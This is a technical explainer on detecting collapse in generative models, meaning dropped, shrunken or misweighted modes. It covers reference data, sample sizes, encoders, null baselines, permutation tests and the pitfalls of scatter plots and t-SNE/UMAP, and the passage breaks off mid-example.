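# Measuring Distributional Collapse in Generative Models: Scatter Plots, Histograms and Divergence Scores

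## What collapse is and the kinds a check must tell apart

A generative model is a program that has learned from examples to produce new items of the same kind, such as images, passages of text, molecules or instrument readings. It draws items at random, and each one is called a sample. A probability distribution specifies what share of draws falls in each region of possible items. The target distribution, P, is the one the model should reproduce, usually the distribution behind the real data in its training set. The model's own distribution, Q, is the one its samples come from. There is no known formula for a distribution such as that of photographs of dogs, so evaluators usually compare two finite sets of samples: real data, called the reference sample, and draws from the model.

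Real data are lumpy. Images of handwritten digits fall into ten groups with little between them, and people's answers to an open question gather around a few positions. A mode, in this field, is a region of that kind, where the distribution concentrates: a cluster, a class, one type of answer. (In elementary statistics the word means the single most common value; the usage here is looser.)

A generative model has collapsed when Q misses parts of P, concentrates on too small a part of it, or covers it in the wrong proportions. For example, a digit model that never produces a 7 shows *mode dropping*, where some mode receives no samples. If its 7s all have the same slant and thickness, it shows *mode shrinkage*, where samples reach the mode but vary less than they should. If it produces a 7 once in fifty draws when the data have one in ten, it shows *misweighting*, where every mode receives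 samples but in the wrong proportions. "Collapse" here covers all three, and one model can have several at once.

### Why the samples can look excellent

Collapse is a property of a set of samples, so each sample can look fine on its own, and quality may even rise as variety falls. Borji (2018), in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, noted that mode dropping generally improves how generated images look, because the model can focus on a few common modes that contain typical samples. He added that human judges care about visual quality and notice missing variety much less.

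Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a family of open language models with a public checkpoint after each stage of training. They had each checkpoint write 16 stories for every prompt and estimated the effective number of different stories among the 16, which would be 1 if all were identical and 16 if none resembled another. This number fell from 6.9 for the base model, which has only learned to continue text, to about 2.6 for two finished assistants. Yet an automated judge preferred the assistants' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of pairings. The assistants' stories were better, but the judge compared stories in pairs, and the sameness shows only across all 16.

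*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation windows while the diversity of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. The average of per-sample grades does not change when good samples turn into copies of one good sample.

### Eight clusters on a ring

A small two-dimensional example shows how the three kinds differ, and it can be used for every check that follows. Researchers have long used a version of it to test generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator described below. For example, *Distribution Fitting for Combating Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) used a set-up from *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) to train a simple network on eight Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters arranged in a circle, and the unmodified network collapsed severely.

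The target distribution P in this example consists of eight round Gaussian clusters with centres evenly spaced on a circle of radius 2. Each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction and contains one eighth of the probability. Neighbouring centres are about 1.5 apart, or fifteen standard deviations, so the clusters have almost no overlap. Three models approximate P imperfectly.

| | Weight of each cluster | Standard deviation inside a cluster | Clusters with samples | Missing mass |
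|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target P | 0.125 on all eight | 0.1 | 8 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.167 on six, 0 on two | 0.1 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Model B | 0.125 on all eight | 0.05 | 8 | 0 |
| Model C | 0.65 on one, 0.05 on the other seven | 0.1 | 8 | 0.525 |

Model A drops modes, model B shrinks them and model C misweights them.

The obvious test is to count the clusters that the model reaches. Borji describes a common version from Srivastava and colleagues. A sample counts as high quality if it lies within three standard deviations of the nearest cluster's centre, and the model has captured a cluster if at least one high-quality sample falls there. With a thousand samples from each model, A captures 6 clusters and B and C capture 8 each, so the test detects collapse in A but not in B or C.

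The quality half of the test does even worse on B. In two dimensions, about 98.9% of the target's own points lie within three standard deviations of their cluster's centre. B's clusters are half as wide, so nearly all of its points fall within that distance, and B scores better than real data. But about a third of the real points in each cluster lie more than 0.15 from the centre, where B places only about 1% of its samples.

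The last column of the table comes from Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, a study of neural samplers, which learn to draw from a distribution known only through a formula. If mode j has weight p(j) in the target and q(j) in the model, the missing mass is the total shortfall:

M = Σ max(p(j) − q(j), 0), summed over all modes.

Model A falls short by 0.125 on each of two clusters, for a total of 0.25. Model C falls short by 0.075 on each of seven, for a total of 0.525. By this measure, C has lost more than twice as much of the target as A, although its cluster count is perfect. Xu splits the missing mass M into two parts: the weight of modes with no samples, and the shortfall in modes that have some. All of A's missing mass is in the first part, and all of C's is in the second. The split also matters outside toy examples. Two of Xu's trained samplers, with the same architecture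 and target, had nearly equal missing mass, but it was divided in opposite ways between the two parts.

M is zero for model B because the formula compares only the weights of modes, which B has right. Shrinkage doesn't change any score computed from the weights alone. *Early Quantization Shrinks Codebook* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes something close to B in image generators that build pictures from a fixed vocabulary of visual tokens. Earlier work had mostly looked for dead tokens, which the model seldom or never uses. The paper points out that even when usage figures are healthy, the tokens can crowd into a small region of the space they should span, and the generated images are then less varied too.

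### Competing names

Papers don't agree on terms for these failures, so anyone who reads that a method "detects mode dropping" has to check what that paper means by it. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an early account of adversarial networks, defines mode collapse as the generator mapping many different random inputs to the same output. Borji distinguishes mode drop, in which the model ignores some modes, from mode collapse, in which it averages several modes into one, possibly at a midpoint between them. *Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training* (2020) treats the two as one, writing "mode drop (or collapse)". In *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018), a model drops a mode when it assigns the mode low density, so both model A and model C would qualify.

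Recent papers are no closer to each other:

- In *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* (2025), mode collapse is the loss of variance inside the modes, which is shrinkage in the terms used here.
- For Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, it is the concentration of samples around one particular point.
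- Zhao and colleagues use it as an umbrella for reduced diversity and coverage.
- Xu observes that the phrase normally denotes modes the sampler never enters, which is dropping.

The names in *CADMA* (2026), a method for measuring coverage, depart furthest from their ordinary meanings. The method pairs each real sample with at most one nearby generated sample. Its "mode dropping" score is the share of real samples that have a generated neighbour but are left unpaired. Its "mode collapse" score is the corresponding surplus of generated samples. According to a footnote, usage varies, and the dropping score excludes real samples with no generated neighbour.

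On the ring, if any two samples in the same cluster can form a pair, model C gets a mode dropping score of about 0.525. Model A, the only one of the three with an absent mode, gets zero, because the real samples in its six surviving clusters can all be paired and the score excludes those in the two empty clusters. Model A's loss appears instead in the method's overall coverage, which falls to 0.75. This is not a mistake in the method, but a reader who took the score's name literally would wrongly conclude that model A had dropped no modes.

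*Model collapse*, as distinct from mode collapse, usually means the decline of models that learn from the output of earlier models. *Position* (2025) examined 28 prominent papers on the subject and distinguished eight definitions of the term. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) used "model collapse" for what most people would now call mode collapse.

### Where each kind arises

The problem first became widely known in generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which dominated image generation in the later 2010s. A GAN trains two networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* explains why this arrangement allows the generator to drop some kinds of image. Older training methods maximised likelihood, the product of the probability densities that the model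 gives to each training example, so giving any example a very low density reduced the whole product. GAN training has no such penalty, and the generator can succeed by producing only a few kinds of convincing image.

According to *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, complete collapse to one output was rare, but partial collapse, such as many pictures of the same dog, was common. On toy data, the generator sometimes produced one mode at a time, moving to another whenever the discriminator learned to reject the current one. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* had already distinguished collapse onto a subset of modes from collapse onto a thin slice within the data. It studied the first kind using images of three stacked digits, which have 1,000 possible combinations. Networks of reasonable size produced all 1,000 without any remedy for collapse, so counting modes could no longer distinguish them.

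Diffusion models, now the dominant method for generating images, start from random noise and remove it step by step. Users push them toward a prompt with classifier-free guidance. At each step, the sampler makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, then combines them as γ × (with) + (1 − γ) × (without). Setting γ = 1 gives the plain conditional model, and larger values move the result past the conditional prediction, away from the unconditional one.

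Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, analyzed how the overshoot affects sampling when a prompt has several valid kinds of image. Early on, while noise still hides the separate modes, strong guidance pulls every trajectory toward their weighted average. Lower-weight modes can still attract trajectories, but few are close enough to reach them, so the modes are misweighted. Late in the process, guidance draws the samples within each mode closer together, which shrinks the mode's spread. The images look sharper despite both effects. In experiments on large image models, strong early guidance likewise reduced overall diversity, and strong late guidance reduced variation in fine detail.

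Pfrommer and colleagues reached a more qualified result from a different simplified model. In their solution, guidance concentrates samples around the image that the sampler would produce from zero noise, and they derive an upper limit on that concentration. Guidance also stretches each component of the distribution, which counteracts the loss of spread. How much variety a given model loses at a given guidance strength therefore has to be measured.

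In language models the usual suspect is reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good answers. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes the typical outcome: a few high-reward answers dominate, equally valid alternatives fade, and quality stays high. GX-Chen, Prakash, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, trace this to the objective itself. Training usually includes a penalty of strength β that holds the model near its starting point π₀. The best possible model under that objective gives an answer y, with reward R(y), a probability proportional to

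π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β).

Small differences in reward therefore become large differences in probability. With β = 0.001, if one answer scores 0.01 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Misweighting this severe is in practice the same as dropping the lower-scoring answer, because a sample of ordinary size is unlikely to contain it. Two answers with equal rewards keep their original ratio, so a correct but unusual solution stays rare relative to a common one with the same reward.

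That argument concerns the optimum of the training objective. Measurements by Karouzos and colleagues suggest that much of the diversity loss happens at other stages of training. One line of Olmo 3 models had lost 62% of the base model's diversity of meaning, averaged over 15 tasks, after supervised fine-tuning on worked answers from only two teacher models, before any reinforcement learning. Models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93%. Reinforcement learning is therefore not the cause of every repetitive chatbot. This does not conflict with the argument of GX-Chen and colleagues, because a finite training run may stop far short of the optimum they describe.

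Training on a model's own outputs can cause every kind of collapse at once. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists lower diversity, fewer rare cases and shrinking variance as effects.

### Plots, counts and scores

There are three kinds of check for these problems. A plot shows model samples beside reference samples so that a person can see differences, such as the two bare patches that model A leaves on the ring. A count divides the data into bins (intervals, classes or clusters) and compares the share of samples in each with the expected share, for example C's 0.65 with the expected 0.125. A score, such as a divergence or a distance between the two sets of samples, reduces the comparison to one or a few numbers and can be used on data with too many dimensions to plot.

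## Setting up the comparison: reference data, sample size, features and a null baseline

Plots, counts and scores all compare model samples with reference data, so the result depends on which real data the evaluator uses, how many samples they draw, and which features represent each sample. A bad choice of any of these can make a sound model look collapsed or hide a collapse.

### Choosing the reference

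The reference should be held-out data, meaning real items from the same source as the training set but not used in training. Training data are a poor substitute, even though there are more of them, because a generative model can memorise particular training examples and reproduce them. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) examined 100,000 images from each of 41 image models. They found that most of the models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, had produced exact copies, but found no conclusive evidence of pixel-for-pixel copying on three larger collections.

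If a model copies an example in the reference sample, the copy is at distance zero from the original. It looks perfectly realistic, and that part of the target looks fully covered, even if the model can produce nothing else nearby. For this reason, *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) gives only secondary weight to the Fréchet inception distance (FID), the usual score for image models. FID compares the mean and covariance of two sets of image features, and lower is better.

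*The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) treats 50,000 real images from the ImageNet training set as a model's output and scores them against all 1.2 million. Their FID is 0.85, compared with 1.92 for DiT-XL/2, a well-known diffusion model. A program that stored those 50,000 images and returned each one once would also score 0.85, even though it could not produce any of the other 96% of the training set.

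Held-out data would not expose that program either, as long as nobody drew more than 50,000 images, because the stored images are themselves fair draws from P. *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025) shows the same problem in two dimensions with two sets of generated points. Both sets follow the same distribution, but only the first sits close to the training points. Their Fréchet distances to the training data are almost identical, while a statistic designed to detect memorisation differs clearly between them (−3.74 for the first and −0.04 for the second).

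Copying therefore needs its own check. *Coreset-Induced Conditional Velocity Flow Matching* (2026) uses three pools of 10,000 handwritten digits: generated images, held-out test images, and random training images. If the model copies, its images lie closer to the training pool than to the test pool. In that experiment, the two sets of distances were distributed almost identically. Published memorisation scores are less reliable because collapse can also trigger them. Two such scores hardly changed when Stein and colleagues replaced the training set with test images that the models could not have memorised. The researchers suggest that one score mostly reflects mode shrinkage and the other image fidelity.

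In *Diagnosing Diversity Collapse and Validating Mask-Conditioned Diffusion for Labeled Microtubule Microscopy*, Koddenbrock, Rapp and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model to generate microscope images of microtubules, thin protein filaments found in cells. They chose the best of 200 checkpoints by comparing generated images with pools of real ones. A reviewer later noticed that about 58% of one pool, and nearly all of another, had also been used for training. When the team repeated the selection with 200 held-out images, the original choice (epoch 315) came second, scoring 0.743 against 0.786 for epoch 350. The gap may be sampling noise, so the overlap did little harm here, but the team had to redo the selection to learn that.

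The class proportions of the generated sample also affect what the comparison can detect. Stein and colleagues requested equal numbers of images per class from every model that takes a class as input. Because the evaluator sets the class weights in this design, the comparison can reveal losses within a class but not misweighting between classes.

### How many samples to draw

Suppose a mode has weight w in the target. A perfect model misses it on one draw with probability 1 − w, and on n independent draws with probability

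(1 − w)ⁿ.

An empty mode is evidence of collapse at the 95% level if a perfect model would leave it empty at most 5% of the time. For a mode with probability w and n independent samples, this requires (1 − w)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − w). When w is small, the minimum n is about 3/w, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and ln(1 − w) ≈ −w.

| Weight of the mode | Samples needed | 3/w |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 (one cluster on the ring) | 23 | 24 |
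| 0.05 | 59 | 60 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 300 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 3,000 |

Karouzos and colleagues drew sixteen stories per prompt from Olmo 3. That is enough to tell whether the model is missing a kind of story only if that kind should have a weight of about 0.17 or more. A kind that a perfect model writes one time in ten is absent from a set of sixteen about 19% of the time, so an average over many prompts is much more informative than any one set.

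The thresholds in the table apply to a single mode that the evaluator named in advance. With many modes, some will be empty by chance. If the target has 100 modes of weight 0.01, a perfect model leaves about five of them empty in 299 draws. With 1,000 equal modes, roughly the situation with the stacked-digit images, and 2,500 samples, each mode stays empty with probability 0.999²⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.082, so a perfect model misses about 82 modes, give or take 8. A reported result of "918 of 1,000 modes captured" at that sample size is what a perfect model would score on average. A perfect model needs about 9,900 samples to have a 95% chance of reaching all 1,000 modes.

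The same arithmetic applies to the reference sample. A kind of image that makes up 1% of the target will be missing from a pool of 200 real images about 13% of the time, and no comparison with that pool can then show that the model never produces it.

Detecting that a model underweights a mode takes more samples than detecting that it drops the mode entirely. Suppose a model gives a mode of weight 0.01 only half that weight. In 299 draws it leaves the mode empty just 22% of the time, so a check for empty modes usually misses the fault. With 2,000 draws, a perfect model puts about 20 samples in the mode and has only about a 4% chance of putting 12 or fewer there. The faulty model does so about 79% of the time. A test's *power* is its probability of detecting a real difference. Here it rises from 22% to 79% with the larger sample and a rule based on the number of samples in the mode.

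The real and generated samples should be the same size. In *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026) prove that the expected logarithm of the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different items in a set, rises with sample size. On three real image collections, the score was still rising at 20,000 images. If an evaluator compares 20,000 real images with 2,000 generated ones, even a perfect model will seem less diverse. Fréchet distances and coverage scores also change with sample size.

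### Choosing the space

The points on the ring have two coordinates, so an evaluator can measure distances between them directly. For images and texts, the evaluator has to choose whether to compare raw data, named attributes, or features from a pretrained network.

Distances between raw pixels detect exact copies but are a poor guide to content, because shifting an image a few pixels sideways changes nearly every pixel value. Named attributes, such as the digit shown, the dominant colour or the position an answer takes, are easy to interpret, but they reveal collapse only in properties someone chose to measure. Koddenbrock and colleagues, for example, compare colours separately for filaments and background. The last checkpoint of their training run matched real backgrounds slightly better than the selected checkpoint did, but matched real filaments worse.

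Most image evaluation uses features from a pretrained network, or *encoder*. For years the standard encoder was Inception-v3, trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. A common replacement is DINOv2, trained without labels on a large and varied collection of images. An encoder discards some differences between images, so its features will not show a collapse confined to those differences.

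Stein and colleagues compared nine encoders against the judgements of more than 1,000 paid participants, who tried to tell generated images from real ones. Outside CIFAR-10, no common measure computed on Inception features correlated strongly with human judgement, and replacing Inception with DINOv2 largely restored the agreement. Heatmaps showed part of the reason. On a collection of portraits, the regions that most influenced the Inception-based distance usually lay outside the face, so a generator could lose variety in faces with little effect on its score. The GAN GigaGAN had a better FID than most of the diffusion models in the study, even though its diversity within classes was much further from that of the real data.

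The same study shows that pooling classes can hide collapse. With strong classifier-free guidance, DiT-XL/2 produced visibly more repetitive images of each class. Its Vendi score within classes fell with every encoder, but its score over all classes together rose with almost all of them, because the pooled score mostly measures differences between classes. When a model takes a class or prompt as input, diversity should be computed separately for each class or prompt.

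Later work confirms that the choice of encoder can reverse a ranking. Vashist and colleagues found that Drifting-L, a one-step image generator, has a better FID than iMF-XL/2 (1.24 against 1.48) but a much worse Fréchet distance in DINOv2 features (213 against 139). Training on the measure makes the disagreement between encoders worse. A variant of the model JiT-H/16 trained to reduce the Fréchet distance in Inception features had an FID of 0.39, down from 1.65, but its distance in DINOv2 features rose from 80 to 124 and its coverage of real images in those features fell.

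Scoring a model in an encoder that had no part in its training is a sensible precaution. *Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space* (2026) does this with CLIP, which learned from images and their captions. One generator in that paper had collapsed almost totally but still got high precision and density in DINOv2 features. Both scores measure fidelity, not coverage, and a better encoder does not change that.

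The choice of encoder can change the result, and DINOv2 is not always the best choice. When Koddenbrock and colleagues repeated their selection with four other encoders, three agreed that epoch 350 was best, while CLIP chose epoch 485. The encoders agreed less on the lower ranks. For example, epoch 315 was 2nd of 200 under DINOv2, 15th under ResNet-50 and 112th under MorphEm. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) compared Vendi scores with people's ratings of diversity and found that the best encoder differed between test sets. Inception features worked well for spotting near-identical images but badly when the background changed and the animal stayed the same.

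For text, the main decision is which kind of variety the encoder should represent. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) tested 21 diversity measures and found that they could not capture diversity of meaning when used with an encoder of writing style. Most of its findings held across different encoders of meaning, though some rankings shifted. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), three text encoders agreed closely, though one deviated slightly on diversity. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), five ways of organising a group of language models ranked in the same order of diversity under two encoders, on all three measures tried. Before relying on any encoder, an evaluator can simulate the relevant kind of collapse in real data, for instance by deleting a topic or repeating one style of answer, and check whether the score changes.

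### The null comparison

Two samples from the same distribution rarely have a distance of exactly zero. To measure how much distance comes from sampling alone, an evaluator can split the reference data at random into two halves, compute the same measure between them, and repeat with new splits to see how much the value varies. Each half must be the same size as the samples used to score the model. For a score between 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images, this null comparison needs 20,000 real images. With fewer, the evaluator must recompute the model's score using samples the size of the available halves.

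Without a null baseline, a score can mislead in either direction. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) measured a null value, the FID between two sets of real images, of 58.6 for ImageNet with 512 images per set. For CIFAR-10 the null value was 24.3 with 2,000 images per set and 1.99 with 25,000, so an FID of 24 could come from a perfect model or a bad one, depending on sample size. Chen then started from random noise and adjusted 512 images until their mean and covariance in Inception features matched the reference. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, less than half the null value of 58.6. A score well below the null value is also a warning, because fair samples from the target distribution would not produce it.

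The null baseline also shows which collapses can't be distinguished from noise. Chen simulated mode shrinkage by moving real features 10% toward their mean. With 2,500 images in each set, the FID was 19.43, compared with 19.50 without shrinkage.

Some measures have a natural value other than zero, which has to be computed from the reference data. Koddenbrock and colleagues measure diversity by the average similarity between images in a set, so a higher score means less diversity. Their real images score 0.88, the selected model 0.89 and the last checkpoint 0.93. By Fréchet distance in DINOv2 features alone, the last checkpoint would have ranked above the selected model, with 0.07 against 0.14.

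Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, express changes in a score in units of the null's standard deviation over independent splits. Shifting the mean of a set of features changed two popular scores, KID and KAD, by nine to twenty-nine units. A rotation that moved the features at least as far, but kept their mean and total spread, changed the scores by less than one unit. They caution that these units depend on how many duplicates the data contain, so duplicates are worth removing first.

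### Turning a score into a test

A permutation test gives the comparison a stated false-alarm rate. Pool the real and generated samples, shuffle the labels "real" and "generated" among them, and recompute the score. Do this B times. If P and Q are the same distribution, the labels carry no information, and the observed labelling is just one of many equally likely ones. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) sets out the formal version: two samples have the same distribution exactly when shuffling the pooled data leaves its joint distribution unchanged. The p-value is

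p = (1 + number of shuffles with a score at least as extreme) / (B + 1).

The added ones account for the observed labelling, which is itself one of the possible labellings, so p can never be zero. With 19 shuffles the smallest possible p is 0.05, and with 999 it is 0.001.

In a small example, the reference sample is 1, 3, 7 and 9 and the model sample is 4, 4.5, 5.5 and 6. Both average 5, but the model's values are closer to 5. The score is the absolute difference between the two groups' average distances from the pooled mean, 5. Real values lie 3 away on average and generated values 0.75, so the score is 2.25. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight values "real", and only the actual labelling and the one that swaps the two groups produce a score that large. The exact p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. Larger samples have too many labellings to list, so one shuffles the labels at random instead.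 If 28 of 999 shuffles scored at least 2.25, the estimated p-value would be (1 + 28)/(999 + 1) = 0.029.

If the score for the same data is instead the difference between the two averages, its observed value is 0, every shuffle is at least as extreme, and p = 1, so this score cannot detect the collapse.

The test on Chen's images uses ZID instead of FID. ZID combines six statistics that are sensitive to shifts and changes of spread. None of 499 shuffles reached the score of the optimised noise, so p = 1/500 = 0.002. For held-out real images, 163 of the 499 shuffles reached the observed score, so p = 164/500 = 0.328.

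Each shuffle must repeat the whole calculation, including any preprocessing that uses the labels. In some of their analyses, Radzikowski and Modrzejewski subtracted each side's mean once, before shuffling. That forces the observed difference in means to zero but not the shuffled ones, so they do not treat those results as calibrated tests. If samples come in groups, such as several answers per prompt, the labels should be shuffled within each group. Running the test on pairs of real samples and counting the false alarms checks the set-up. Chen did this 500 times at the 5% level and got a rejection rate of 4.8%.

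### What a non-rejection leaves open

A large p-value means that this score, in this feature space, at this sample size, did not separate the two samples. How reassuring that is depends on the test's power, which the evaluator can estimate. The procedure in *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) is to fix two different distributions and a sample size, draw a fresh pair of samples many times, run the full test on each pair, and record the share of rejections. For collapse, the natural pair of distributions is real data and real data with a planted collapse.

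How well a metric detects collapse depends strongly on the kind of collapse. With 200 images in each set, Chen removed two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. A permutation test on FID detected the change 93% of the time, while one on recall, a coverage measure, detected it only 10% of the time. When Chen shrank all the features by 5%, the FID test detected the change 8% of the time, barely above its false-alarm rate, while the test on ZID detected it 97% of the time.

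Radzikowski and Modrzejewski used 780 samples from each distribution in five feature spaces for music, audio and images. KAD detected a 10% shrinkage in every run, while KID missed it in most. They also deleted half of one of ten clusters, choosing the cluster where this shifted the overall mean least. They call this a mode drop, but in the terms used here it is misweighting. None of the tests they tried, including one that combines many kernels, detected it often. More data can help. On image features, KAD detected the rotation in 3 of 20 runs with 780 samples and in every run with 10,000 or more.

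Showing that two distributions are close requires a margin fixed in advance. Koddenbrock and colleagues asked 11 experts to pick the real image from pairs of real and generated ones, and the experts were right 50.9% of the time. Because a result near chance could reflect too few trials, the team also tested whether accuracy lay within 10 percentage points of chance, and it did (p = 0.033). This shows that the experts could not reliably tell individual generated images from real ones, but the test did not measure variety across the set.

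A rejection is also limited evidence, because almost any model fails with enough samples. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski compared ten real models with their data, and nearly every test rejected every model. A small p-value shows that Q differs from P, but not by how much or whether the difference is a collapse.

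## Looking at scatter plots: what two dimensions show and hide

A scatter plot draws each sample as a dot at the position given by two coordinates. When the data have only two coordinates, the plot leaves nothing out, so GAN researchers tested their methods on artificial two-dimensional targets.

### The ring and the grid

Two such targets became standard, and Lin, Khetan and colleagues (2017), in *PacGAN*, define both exactly. Their ring has eight round Gaussian clusters centred on a circle of radius 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. Their grid has 25 clusters with a standard deviation of 0.05, centred at the points whose coordinates are each −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4. (Models A, B and C imitate a ring with much wider clusters.)

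The three-standard-deviation rule for high-quality samples is used with these plots. Lin and colleagues confirmed on both targets that 98.9% of real samples pass it. The cutoff would need to change in higher dimensions, because in ten, only about 47% of a cluster's own points would pass.

The table gives their averages over ten trials, with 2,500 samples per trial. PacGAN is a GAN whose discriminator judges several samples together, which makes a lack of variety easier to detect. The number in its name is how many samples the discriminator judges at once. Minibatch discrimination is an older remedy for collapse that also lets the discriminator compare samples.

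| | Ring: clusters reached (of 8) | Ring: high-quality samples | Grid: clusters reached (of 25) | Grid: high-quality samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GAN | 6.3 | 98.2% | 17.3 | 94.8% |
| Minibatch discrimination | 4.3 | 36.6% | 23.8 | 79.9% |
| PacGAN2 | 7.9 | 95.6% | 23.8 | 91.3% |
| PacGAN4 | 7.8 | 95.9% | 24.8 | 93.6% |

On the grid, the plain GAN missed nearly a third of the clusters but produced a larger share of high-quality samples than either version of PacGAN. A scatter plot beside the target makes the missing clusters obvious. With the same architecture, minibatch discrimination covered almost all of the grid but only about half of the ring, so success on one toy target is weak evidence of success on another.

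In a panel two inches wide, each cluster of the published ring is only about 1.3 millimetres across, not much wider than an ordinary dot. Readers can see whether a cluster is there, but they have to zoom in to see whether it has shrunk.

### Dots on top of dots

Suppose an evaluator plots 1,000 samples from each of models A, B and C in separate panels, next to 1,000 from the target. Model A's empty areas and model B's narrow clusters are easy to see. It is harder to see that model C has about 650 samples in one cluster and 50 in each of the others, while the target has 125 in each.

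In a panel three inches wide with dots three points across (about a millimetre), a spot at the centre of a cluster lies under about 3 dots if the cluster has 50 samples, 7.5 if it has 125, and 39 if it has 650. If the dots are opaque, all three centres look solid, an effect called overplotting. The usual remedy is to make the dots nearly transparent. At 5% opacity, the three centres are about 14%, 32% and 87% dark, and model C's fault is easy to see. Dividing the plane into small cells and colouring each by its count also works.

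Unequal sample sizes cause a different error. In a two-dimensional Gaussian cluster of n points, the point farthest from the centre typically lies about √(2 ln n) standard deviations out, which is 3.1 for 125 points and 3.8 for 1,250. If a plot shows 10,000 real samples and 1,000 generated ones, each spread evenly over eight clusters, a perfect model's clusters look almost a fifth narrower than the real ones, which resembles mode shrinkage.

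The order of drawing matters when the real and generated samples share a panel. If the real dots are drawn last, they cover model B's narrow clusters completely. Drawing the generated dots last makes the shrinkage visible, because the real dots show as a fringe around each cluster.

### Three ways to flatten high-dimensional data

The features of an image usually have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so a scatter plot needs a rule for reducing them to two. Three rules are common.

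*Principal component analysis* (PCA) subtracts the mean from the data, finds the direction along which the points have the largest variance, then finds the direction of largest variance at right angles to the first. The two plotted coordinates are each point's positions along these directions. Because the plot is an orthogonal projection of the data, two points can look closer together than they are, but never farther apart.

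A fixed projection such as PCA can hide missing mass, but it cannot make covered mass look missing. If a patch of a PCA plot contains 10% of the real samples and no generated ones, the region of the full space that projects onto that patch contains the same 10% and no generated samples either. Apart from sampling error, the model is therefore missing at least 10% of the target distribution.

*t-SNE* tries to preserve neighbourhoods instead. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the procedure:

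1. For each point i, give every other point j a similarity proportional to exp(−d²/(2σᵢ²)), where d is the distance between them in the full space. Scale these similarities to add up to 1.
2. Choose the width σᵢ separately for each point so that it has about the same effective number of neighbours as every other point. The user sets this number, called the perplexity, and 30 is a common default.
3. Average the similarities in the two directions, from i to j and from j to i.
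4. Give each point a position on the page. There, the similarity of two points at distance r is proportional to 1/(1 + r²).
5. Move the points step by step to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch, between the two sets of similarities.

The second step already hides one kind of collapse, the narrowing of a well-separated cluster. If the cluster becomes half as wide, the widths σᵢ inside it also halve, and the similarities stay the same. A t-SNE map of model B's samples would therefore look like a map of the target's samples.

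*UMAP* works in a similar way. It links each point to its k nearest neighbours, then searches for a two-dimensional layout with matching links (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*). The strength of a link depends on distance relative to that point's own neighbours, so UMAP also largely evens out differences in density.

### Which samples to fit the map on

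For detecting lost modes, it is better to fit PCA to the reference sample alone than to the reference and generated samples pooled together. Suppose a mode has 10% of the reference data and lies five units from the rest. It adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 25 = 2.25 to the variance along the direction that separates it from the rest. If the model has dropped the mode and half the pooled samples are generated, the mode has only 5% of the pool and adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 25, or about 1.19. That direction may then no longer be among the top two, so the scatter plot may not show the loss.

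Directions fitted to the reference data alone have the opposite weakness. If the model's samples are all displaced in a direction in which real data hardly vary, the plot doesn't show it, while a plot using directions fitted to the pooled data does once the displacement is large enough. Drawing both plots takes little work.

In *Escaping from Collapsing Modes in a Constrained Space*, Chang, Lin and colleagues (2018) studied BEGAN, a GAN whose discriminator includes an encoder. They fitted PCA to the reference alone, and each plot showed the encoder's 64-number descriptions of 6,400 real and 6,400 generated faces. When BEGAN collapsed around epoch 23, the generated cloud visibly changed shape, but the model's own measure of convergence gave no clear sign of trouble. They chose PCA over t-SNE because they cared more about density and overall distribution than about which points were neighbours.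 They refitted the PCA directions at every epoch while the encoder was still training, so a reader can compare the two clouds within a panel but not positions across panels.

Standard t-SNE cannot add new points to a finished map, so real and generated samples must be mapped together, and each set affects where the other lands. UMAP can add new points, but it places them according to their nearest neighbours among the points already mapped, so a generated sample unlike any real one can land inside a cluster of real samples.

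### A collapse that every pair of coordinates hides

Take a target with eight tight, equally likely clusters in three dimensions, at the corners (±1, ±1, ±1) of a cube. The model keeps only the four corners whose coordinates multiply to +1:

(1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1).

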